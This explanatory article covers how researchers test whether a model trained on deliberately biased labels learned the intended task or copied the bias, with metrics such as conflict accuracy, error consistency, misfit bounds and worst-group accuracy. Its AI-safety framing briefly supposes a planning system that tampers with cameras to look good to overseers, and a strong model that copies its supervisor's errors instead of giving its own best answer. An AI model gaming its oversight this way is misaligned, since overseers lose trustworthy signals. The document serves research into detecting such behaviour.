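# Measuring whether a model learned the intended behaviour from biased labels

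## Experiments with deliberately biased labels

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from labelled examples, such as restaurant reviews with scores or arithmetic statements marked true or false. The people or systems that produce the labels make mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm because they have no pattern for a model to learn, but a model can learn systematic ones. If annotators consistently mark long answers as good, a model trained on their labels may learn to judge the quality of answers or just to measure their length, and its judgements will look the same for most answers either way.

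To study this problem, researchers choose a task with known answers and plant a systematic error in the training labels. They then test whether a model trained on those labels learned the task or the error. The source of the labels is called the *supervisor*, and may be a weak model, a written rule or a person. The model trained on them is the *student*, and the systematic error is the *planted bias*. The researchers also keep some correct labels, the *held-out truth*, which they use only to evaluate the student.

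Much of the interest in these experiments comes from AI safety. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a planning system that picks actions according to how good the predicted camera footage looks to its overseers. Such a system could score well by tampering with the cameras. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied the same worry to labels. A student far more capable than its human supervisor might learn to predict what the human would say, errors included, instead of giving its own best answer. Ordinary training offers little protection, since its objective is to match the labels. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would be no better than the supervisor, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out, so good results depend on the student imitating somewhat imperfectly.

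Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a student model has learned the task or learned to copy its supervisor. If the student disagrees with the supervisor on an item, it has either avoided an error or made one, and nobody can tell which without the correct answer. Agreement doesn't distinguish the two possibilities either, because both kinds of student agree with the supervisor wherever the supervisor is right. The experimenter needs items on which the bias and the truth give different answers, and has to know both to find them. *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a study of learning that settles on wrong answers, injects bias by hand for this reason, since the source and size of the bias, and even the true objective, may be unobservable in real systems. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about questions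 that human experts can't answer, where there would be no ground truth for measuring progress. Researchers therefore use questions that people can answer, but train the student as if the answers were unknown.

These experiments sacrifice some realism. Burns and colleagues concede that today's weak models may make different errors from those people would make when supervising a system more capable than themselves. They add that it may be easier to keep a model from copying a weak model than from copying a person, because future models may represent human behaviour in much more detail.

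### Four kinds of experiment

The best-known design takes its labels from a weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made three training runs for each comparison. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels to create the supervisor, then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's predictions for fresh examples. In the third run, they fine-tuned the larger model on true labels instead to find the *ceiling*, the score the student might have reached with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. They trained the two models on separate sets of examples and tested on held-out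 sets.

Experimenters have more control when they write the wrong rule themselves. In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues flipped some true labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as a weak model's labels. They flipped the labels of the items with the longest prompts in one version, the shortest in another, and a random selection in a third. Mallen and colleagues wrote a different wrong rule for each task for the models they call "quirky". When the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, their rule only checks the second sentence for negation words such as "not" or "never". Their rule for addition accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. They wanted somewhat plausible mistakes, which random noise would not have produced.

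Sometimes every label is correct and the bias lies in the choice of examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using reviews filtered so that those mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and the others never did. A model could fit this data by reading the review or by only checking whether it mentioned ambiance. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. In another of their set-ups, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and is always right in training, so a model could fit the data equally well by agreeing with the user or by working out the answer.

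The remaining design trains on easy examples and tests on hard ones, to simulate a supervisor who is reliable only up to a certain difficulty. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cut-off, which they varied between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) divided six language benchmarks into ten grades of difficulty and trained on one grade at a time. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test grades widened, and at wide gaps it sometimes left a model worse than no training.

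Some of these designs isolate the bias better than others. A low score on hard chess puzzles may mean that the student learned the wrong lesson from the easy ones, or it may only reflect the difficulty of the hard puzzles. Difficulty also depends on how it is measured. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by the results of thousands of language models, and the ranking had little to do with school grade, question length or most other common measures. A set that is easy for a human supervisor may therefore not be easy for the student. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked beyond difficulty and tested reward models, which score other models' answers, on 69 different shifts between training and test data. The reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and instead favoured personas that resemble internet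 text.

Adding a known distraction is one way to tell whether a model learned the wrong lesson or simply could not do the task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The distractions most prominent to the model reduced performance the most. On other data, where statements could be sorted by factual accuracy or political leaning, most methods found the more prominent feature, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

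Labels from a weak model have a different drawback. The experimenter knows which labels are wrong but has no rule that connects them, and Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown. The supervisor's accuracy is also a poor guide to what the student will learn. When Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only the pattern of errors, their results varied widely. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than the labels, while students that could reproduce the supervisor exactly, because its features were a subset of their own, hardly improved on it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why for linear models, where a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In a small example from the paper, the supervisors have an average squared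 error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Researchers also combine the designs. Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's verdict to the end of every prompt as a stated opinion, so that copying it took no skill. Students then covered about 0.2% of the distance to the ceiling on average, compared with roughly 20% on the original prompts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used a weak supervisor on data with a misleading cue, including Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species. In their mathematical model, the result depends on how common the exceptions to the cue are. If exceptions make up the same share of the supervisor's training data and the student's, the student always outperforms the supervisor, given enough labels.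 The gain tends to shrink as the difference between the two shares grows, and can disappear.

### Agreement and conflict sets

That share affects test scores just as strongly. Suppose the experimenter knows, for each test item, both the true answer and the answer the planted bias would give. The items on which the two answers match form the *agreement set*, and those on which they differ form the *conflict set*, also called cue-conflicting examples. The *conflict rate*, *c*, is the fraction of test items in the conflict set.

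With *N* items in all, the conflict set holds *cN* of them and the agreement set holds (1 − *c*)*N*. Multiplying the size of each set by the student's accuracy on it gives the number of correct answers there. Adding the two numbers and dividing by *N* gives

accuracy = (1 − *c*) × agreement-set accuracy + *c* × conflict accuracy

where *conflict accuracy* is accuracy against the truth on the conflict set alone.

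A student that always follows the planted bias gets everything right on the agreement set and everything wrong on the conflict set, so its accuracy is 1 − *c*. On a test set with a conflict rate of 1% it scores 99%, which most readers would take for mastery of the task. The same student scores 50% if half the items are conflicts. Without the conflict rate, an accuracy figure is therefore close to uninterpretable as a measure of whether the student learned the intended behaviour.

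Training data also has a conflict rate, which can differ from the test set's. In the restaurant reviews of Wichers and colleagues, the rate is zero in training and one at test. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a similar experiment and gives the counts. Africa and Mani's filter kept 4,038 reviews in which a mention of ambiance went with a positive score and its absence with a negative one. They trained the biased model on half of these and used 4,279 counter-examples as the test set. The two groups together have a conflict rate of about 51%, so ambiance barely predicted sentiment until the filter made it a perfect predictor. A test set made up entirely of conflicts is a sensitive test for copying, but it doesn't measure ordinary competence, because a student that had lost all ability to judge sentiment would also do badly on it.

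The conflict set is also narrower than the set of the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor that follows a biased rule may make random errors too, and if it mislabels an item that the rule gets right, that item belongs to the agreement set. When the supervisor is a weak model and nobody knows a rule that describes its errors, researchers usually treat all the items it gets wrong as the conflict set, which mixes random errors with those caused by bias.

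### A running example

In this fictitious example, a test set has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. A simple cue rule gives the right answer on 900 items (the agreement set) and the wrong answer on the other 100 (the conflict items), so the conflict rate is 0.1. The supervisor follows the rule but makes random errors on 150 items in the agreement set, so it is right on 750 items, or 75%. To keep the arithmetic simple, it makes no random errors on conflict items, where departing from the rule would give the right answer. The ceiling model, which is the student model trained on true labels, is right on 870 of the 900 agreement items and 80 of the 100 conflict items, or 95% overall.

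Three training methods, all using the supervisor's labels, produce three students. Student A copies the cue without the noise, so it gets all 900 agreement items right and none of the 100 conflicts. Student B follows the intended task, though less exactly than the ceiling model, and gets 800 agreement items and 80 conflicts right. Student C mixes the two behaviours and gets 860 and 50. Student A's behaviour has some precedent. Burns and colleagues added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, and the student recovered close to the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise.

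| Model | Correct on agreement set (of 900) | Correct on conflict set (of 100) | Correct overall (of 1,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 750 | 0 | 750 | 75% |
| Ceiling | 870 | 80 | 950 | 95% |
| Student A | 900 | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| Student B | 800 | 80 | 880 | 88% |
| Student C | 860 | 50 | 910 | 91% |

All three students beat their supervisor by at least 13 percentage points. Student C has the highest accuracy and Student B the lowest, but B matches the ceiling model on the conflict set, where Student A gets every item wrong. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which student best learned the task.

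## Agreement with the planted bias and with the truth

Counting how often each of the three students gives the cue rule's answer is one way to find out which of them copied the rule. Student A always gives it. Student B gives it on the 800 agreement items it gets right, where the rule and the truth coincide, and on the 20 conflict items it gets wrong, so it agrees with the rule on 82% of the test set. Student C agrees with the rule on 91% of the test set, and the ceiling model on 89%.

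These figures overstate the copying because the rule is usually right. Even the ceiling model, which learned from true labels, agrees with it on 89% of items. Overall agreement can also fall because a student is worse at the task. Student B agrees with the rule less often than the ceiling model only because it makes 70 more mistakes on the agreement set; both follow the rule on 20 of the 100 conflict items.

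| Model | Agreement with cue rule, whole test set | Agreement with cue rule, conflict set | Conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Student B | 82% | 20% | 80% |
| Student C | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| Ceiling | 89% | 20% | 80% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row because each conflict item has only two possible answers, the true one and the one the biased rule gives. Every wrong answer on these items therefore agrees with the bias, even if it is an ordinary mistake. The ceiling model's 20% is the agreement to expect from ordinary mistakes, so only agreement above that suggests that a student picked up the bias from its supervisor.

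Some papers report overall agreement but not the conflict set. In a binary task, the reader can still recover conflict accuracy. Accuracy and overall agreement count the agreement set identically and differ only on the conflicts, so

accuracy − overall agreement = *c* × (2 × conflict accuracy − 1)

For Student B, the left side is 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06. Dividing by the conflict rate of 0.1 gives 0.6, which corresponds to a conflict accuracy of 0.8. A positive difference between accuracy and agreement means the student gets more than half the conflicts right. Student C gets exactly half right, since its accuracy and agreement are both 91%.

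Another approach is to correct for the agreement expected by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will agree on at least 81% of items. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value. Error consistency with the cue rule is 1.00 for Student A, 0.48 for Student C, 0.21 for the ceiling model and 0.08 for Student B. This order is more sensible than the order by raw agreement, but B and the ceiling model still get different scores even though they treat the conflict items alike. The correction uses the student's accuracy, the rule's accuracy and their agreement. The subtraction above uses the same three numbers and answers the question directly.

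With more than two possible answers, a student can be wrong on the conflict set in a way the bias would not predict. Suppose a test has four options and a student gets 50 of 100 conflict items right. The other 50 answers might all be the biased one, or they might be spread over the other two wrong options, and conflict accuracy is the same in both cases. Bias agreement is ambiguous too, because it falls both when the student learns the truth and when it starts making new mistakes. Error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues note that it gives a perfect score of 1 to two models that are always wrong but in different ways, whereas their own measure counts such answers as disagreements. For a planted bias, the simplest remedy is to report the shares of conflict items with the correct answer, the biased answer and any other wrong answer.

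### Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes

When the supervisor is a weak model, there is no planted rule to compare the student with, only the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues converted language tasks to two-way choices and measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors, separating cases where the supervisor was right from cases where it was wrong. Agreement when the supervisor is right mostly reflects competence, so agreement when it is wrong is the closest available substitute for agreement with a bias.

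Without any special training method, students' overall agreement with the supervisor was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the students share some of the supervisor's errors. Larger students agreed with fewer of these errors than smaller ones. This was less expected, because the larger students were trained to match the supervisor's labels, had more capacity to do so, and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

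Larger students may also agree with fewer of the supervisor's errors because they know more, since in a two-way choice, disagreeing with an error means getting the item right. A small student may share an error because it learned it from the labels or because the question is too hard for it. Comparing each student with a ceiling model of the same size helps separate these causes. If the ceiling model makes the same mistakes without having seen the weak labels, copying can't be the cause.

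Random errors in the labels also make the measure harder to interpret. In the running example, the supervisor gets 250 items wrong. Student A repeats the 100 conflict errors and none of the 150 random ones, so it agrees with 40% of the supervisor's errors. It therefore seems to have corrected most of them, even though it copied the bias perfectly.

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce copying with a confidence loss, an added term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. This substantially lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, agreement fell below accuracy against the truth, so the students matched the true labels, which they had never seen, better than the labels they were trained on. By the formula above, these students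 must have been right on more than half of the items their supervisors got wrong.

Agreement also shows how closely students copy a supervisor that they are able to match exactly. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor saw only the first *k* features of the representation and learned from 10,000 true labels. It then labelled 13,000 more examples for the students, which saw all of the supervisor's features and others, so they were able to match it. On the test set, the students agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was correct, but less than 100% of the time. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to finite data and a light penalty on large weights.

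In their experiments on language tasks, the researchers also tried flipping the labels on which the ceiling model was least confident, or most confidently right. They tracked agreement during training and found that the error patterns differed in timing as well as in outcome. With a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and later began to learn the errors. They began to learn them much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout when the errors were random. A copying score therefore depends on when in training it is measured, and two methods' scores may differ only because training stopped at different points.

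The confidence loss helped far less when the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt. On average, students trained with it closed about 5% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, compared with about 80% on the original prompts, and the results varied widely between tasks. One plausible reason is that rewarding confidence strengthens whatever the student already predicts. If copying the supervisor's verdict is the easiest thing to learn, the student may become confident in the verdicts it copies.

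### Scoring against the truth and the bias together

When the bias follows a written rule, the experimenter knows the biased answer to every item and can score a model against both that answer and the true one. Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models for this purpose, using 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions with a false rule for each. Under the false rule for city locations, a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. Under the one for book authors, anyone with the right first name counts as the author. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the false rule when it contained "Bob".

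The researchers wanted to know whether a model that answers as Bob still represents the correct answer internally. They trained *probes*, linear classifiers that read a model's activations, on prompts containing "Alice" and applied them to prompts containing "Bob". With Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. With Bob, they differ on the questions where his rule is wrong, which make up the conflict set.

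A probe gives each statement a score instead of classifying it as true or false. Mallen and colleagues therefore used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. On the conflict set, Bob's labels are the reverse of the correct labels, so a probe with an AUROC of *x* against the correct labels has an AUROC of 1 − *x* against Bob's. An AUROC of 1 against the correct labels means that the probe ranks statements by truth, and an AUROC of 0 means that it ranks them by Bob's rule.

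Suppose the conflict set has two true statements, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 0.75 against the truth and 0.25 against Bob's labels. Adding 1 to every score would change neither figure, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. This makes it useful for a probe whose cut-off between "true" and "false" no longer fits the new prompts. It also means a high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts, which need a cut-off in the right place.

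Probes trained on Alice's answers still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, even though the models gave Bob's answers. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On all of these questions, including those where Bob's rule is right, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and one trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts reached 0.53. The 0.53 is partly due to the questions Bob gets right, and on its own it might be mistaken for guessing. On the conflict set, where Bob's rule is wrong, a probe that followed Bob perfectly would score 0.

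AUROC, unlike conflict accuracy, requires the conflict set to contain both true and false statements. In the authors dataset, a correct author always has the right first name, so Bob's rule is wrong only about false statements. The conflict set therefore contains no true statements, and Mallen and colleagues left the dataset out of this comparison.

Canavan and colleagues also scored methods against two sets of labels, but their second set was for a different question, rather than being wrong answers to the same one. They used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. They tested ways of getting answers from the language model Llama 3.1 8B without true labels for the task. When the prompt was about political stance, all the methods matched the stance labels better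 than the correctness labels. When it was about factual correctness, all of them still did, except ensembles of probes built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations.

The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When prompted to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the requested labels, or better. Scored against the requested labels alone, the methods would have seemed unable to do the task. The toxicity labels showed that they had found a real pattern in the data, but not the requested one. However, stance may be easier to judge than factual correctness, so a method that tried to do both tasks might also match the stance labels better. The stronger evidence is that the predictions kept following the same feature when the question changed.

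In their mathematics experiment, Canavan and colleagues measured how each distraction affected accuracy, using word problems from the GSM8K dataset. When the prompt included a claim that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2.

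A method can copy the professor often and still lose only 10 points of overall accuracy, because the professor is right half the time. Suppose a method is normally 80% accurate and follows the professor on a third of the questions. Its overall accuracy falls only to 70%, but it scores 87% on the questions the professor got right and 53% on those he got wrong, a difference of about 33 points.

### Disagreement with the supervisor

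All these measures need true labels. Disagreement with the supervisor does not, since anyone can count how often two models differ, and there is a theorem that ties it to improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measured the error of a prediction by its average squared distance from the truth. The average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's is the *misfit*. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

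student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit between the student's predictions and its labels is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A larger misfit guarantees a larger improvement over the supervisor.

The result depends on four assumptions. First, the loss is squared error. Second, the set of functions the student can choose from is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. Third, the true function is in the set. Fourth, the student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole data distribution, not just a sample.

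The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the functions available to the student form a region with no dents or holes. The truth lies inside this region, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the truth would keep the student inside the region and bring it closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because it is already at the closest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

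Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the functions the student can learn get closer to the truth and the sample grows. In their experiments on simulated data and molecules, the gain was close to the misfit, but the extra terms were not always small. On one solubility dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which serves as an estimate of the student's error, was −0.89. A squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. They also used this difference to choose between students trained by different supervisors. The chosen student was the best one on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, it had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student.

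The assumption about the truth is crucial. Li and Cai constructed two situations with the same supervisors, students and unlabelled data but different truths. One supervisor's labels contain a component that its student cannot represent, so the student drops it, and the misfit is 1 in both situations. In the first, the dropped component was part of the truth, and the error rises from 3.25 for the supervisor to 4.25 for the student. In the second, the component pointed away from the truth, and the error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. An experimenter cannot determine which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data.

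Charikar and colleagues observed the same reversal in simulations. When they gave the supervisor a better internal representation of the data than they gave the student, the misfit between the two measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they cut the data for learning the representations from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The student, which was the larger network, then learned the worse representation, and its misfit with the supervisor again measured lost accuracy.

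Most experiments with planted biases involve classification, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They still assume that the student's set of options is convex and includes the truth. Their training objective also swaps the student's output and the label in the standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. This swap changes the measure, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also criticises this line of work for typically ignoring the statistical dependence that training creates between supervisor and student, and for not explaining why improvement usually requires a larger student.

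Goel and colleagues found some evidence that, in classification, students gain more on tasks where they differ more from their supervisors. They compared 12 pairs of language models on 15 datasets. But a trend across many tasks is weak evidence about any one student. Suppose a student in the running example disagrees with the cue rule on 180 items, all in the agreement set. It agrees with the rule on 82% of items, the same as Student B, but it is wrong on those 180 items and on the 100 conflicts, so its accuracy is 72%, compared with 88% for B.

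Even a real gain doesn't show that the student learned the intended task. Student A disagrees with its supervisor's labels on exactly the 150 items where the supervisor made a random error. The supervisor is wrong on 25% of items and A corrects 15%, which leaves A with a 10% error rate. A therefore improves by the full amount of its disagreement, as the inequality would suggest, but still gives the biased answer on every conflict item. The theorem is about average error, which falls whether the student removes random noise or a bias.

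### Other wrong rules and scores near one half

The conflict set avoids these problems, but it only tests for the planted rule. In a two-way choice, any answer that departs from that rule on a conflict item counts as correct, whatever the student's reason for giving it. In the addition task of Mallen and colleagues, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the conflict set consists of correct sums, which he rejects, and sums with that error, which he accepts. A student that checked only the first digit would accept the correct sums and reject the others, so its conflict accuracy would be 100% even though it had never learned to add.

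A student that accepts sums with an error in a later digit would make those mistakes in the agreement set. Experimenters therefore need to consider agreement-set accuracy alongside conflict accuracy, because a student with high conflict accuracy but low agreement-set accuracy may be following a rule nobody planted. They can also build a separate conflict set for each rule they suspect. Canavan and colleagues did something similar with Civil Comments by testing every combination of requested and competing features.

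No list of the unintended properties a model might have learned will be complete. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels by requiring its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation to add up to one. Any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can satisfy that requirement perfectly, so which property a probe learns depends on other things, such as the wording of the prompt and the details of training.

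Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues also show that a score of 50% can be misleading. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy against the truth fell to 50%, the same as guessing. But when they scored the same probes on identifying the added word, those trained with two of the methods did very well. Contrast-consistent search gave divided results over 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, and in many of those runs the probe identified the word every time.

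In a later experiment, they described a character's general attitude to companies without ever stating her answer. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies, and most of the others did not. Few probes would therefore score close to the average over these runs, so a conflict accuracy or AUROC near 0.5 means little until the experimenter has looked at individual runs.

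A single student can also be a mixture. Student C gets half the conflict items right, and it isn't guessing everywhere, because it gets 96% of the agreement set right. It might guess whenever the cue and the content of an item point to different answers, or it might reliably follow the cue on some kinds of item and the truth on others. With four options, the shares would distinguish these cases. A guesser would give the true answer 25% of the time, the biased answer 25% and another wrong answer 50%, while a student that switched between cue and truth would give no other wrong answers. With only two options, the experimenter can retrain the student with different random starting values. If it gets mostly the same 50 items right each time, some feature of the items probably determines when it follows the cue, and dividing the conflict set by type of item may reveal that feature.

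## Worst-group accuracy

To find *worst-group accuracy*, the experimenter also divides the test set into groups by type of item, then measures accuracy on each group and reports the lowest figure. In most papers, a group is one combination of a true label and a value of the cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses three datasets grouped this way. In one of them, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is again a negation word in the second sentence. The three labels and two values of the cue (present or absent) make six groups.

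With *m* groups, the definition is

worst-group accuracy = min(accuracy on group 1, …, accuracy on group *m*)

The running example doesn't specify which items have which label, so for now it has only two groups, the agreement set and the conflict set.

| Model | Agreement set | Conflict set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Student B | 89% | 80% | 80% |
| Student C | 96% | 50% | 50% |
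| Ceiling | 97% | 80% | 80% |

Every model does worst on the conflict set, so its worst-group accuracy equals its conflict accuracy. The two measures can differ if a model does worse on the agreement set, or if the groups are also split by label.

### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset for this measure is Waterbirds, which Liu and colleagues used for weak-to-strong training. Its bias comes from the choice of examples. Sagawa and colleagues built it from bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background. A model can therefore do well in training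 by relying on either the bird or the background.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of images in each.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The conflict set consists of the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, so the conflict rate is 5% in training and 50% at test. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the test set to measure the rare groups accurately. With the training proportions, a test set of this size would have only about 68 waterbirds on land.

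A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fine-tuned in the usual way to minimise average error, reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test set but only 60.0% on the worst group. This gap did not appear in training, where the model classified every image correctly, including the exceptions to the cue.

The case for measuring worst-group accuracy is clearest when training stops early. After a single pass through the data, the classifier had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a model using only the background would score. Stopping early lowered average accuracy by less than four points and worst-group accuracy by 53 points.

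Sagawa and colleagues also tested *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error on the worst training group instead of the average error. After a wider search over training settings, it reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%, so someone choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked the model that failed on more than a third of one group.

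### Which average?

These averages are not the share of test images that the model classified correctly. Because the test set contains far more exceptions than the training set, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training data:

adjusted average = sum over groups of (share of training set × test accuracy on the group)

The result estimates accuracy on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. The larger test groups make each accuracy more reliable, and the weights restore the original mix. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same procedure, citing the uncertainty caused by the small number of minority images.

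Reweighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy, but it can change the average substantially. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 11% of the test set, so getting all of them wrong would lower the adjusted average by 1.2 points and the unadjusted average by 11 points.

The effect is also large for CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match images with captions. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports CLIP's accuracy on each Waterbirds group without training on the dataset. The table shows the results for two CLIP image encoders. The other measures are calculated from the group accuracies and image counts.

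| | CLIP with ViT-B/32 | CLIP with another encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 50.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 94.4% | 86.0% |
| Average over test images | 64.9% | 77.2% |
| Average adjusted to training proportions | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Plain mean of the four groups | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Conflict accuracy | 40.0% | 61.0% |
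| Worst-group accuracy | 34.6% | 50.9% |

ViT-B/32 gains more than 22 points from the adjustment, though its answers don't change. CLIP never saw the training set, so the training proportions have no special significance for it. A reader comparing averages from two papers therefore needs to know how each one weighted the groups.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "adjusted accuracy" to mean accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size, which is the plain mean in the table. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls the same quantity average group accuracy. The plain mean gives the exceptions more weight than they have in the training data, whereas the adjustment by Sagawa and colleagues restores their much smaller training weight.

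### How it differs from conflict accuracy

Conflict accuracy pools all the examples on which the cue misleads, so good accuracy on a large group can hide poor accuracy on a small one. In the right-hand column of the table, conflict accuracy is 61%, but the model gets barely half of the waterbirds on land right. The pooled figure is higher because the model does better on landbirds on water, and there are 3.5 times as many of them.

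In the running example, suppose the true answer is "yes" for 80 of the 100 conflict items and "no" for the other 20. Student B might get 80% of the items in each class right. At the extreme, it might instead get all the "yes" items right and all the "no" items wrong, perhaps because it answers "yes" whenever the content and the cue conflict. Its conflict accuracy is 80% either way, but its worst-group accuracy is 80% in the first case and 0% in the second.

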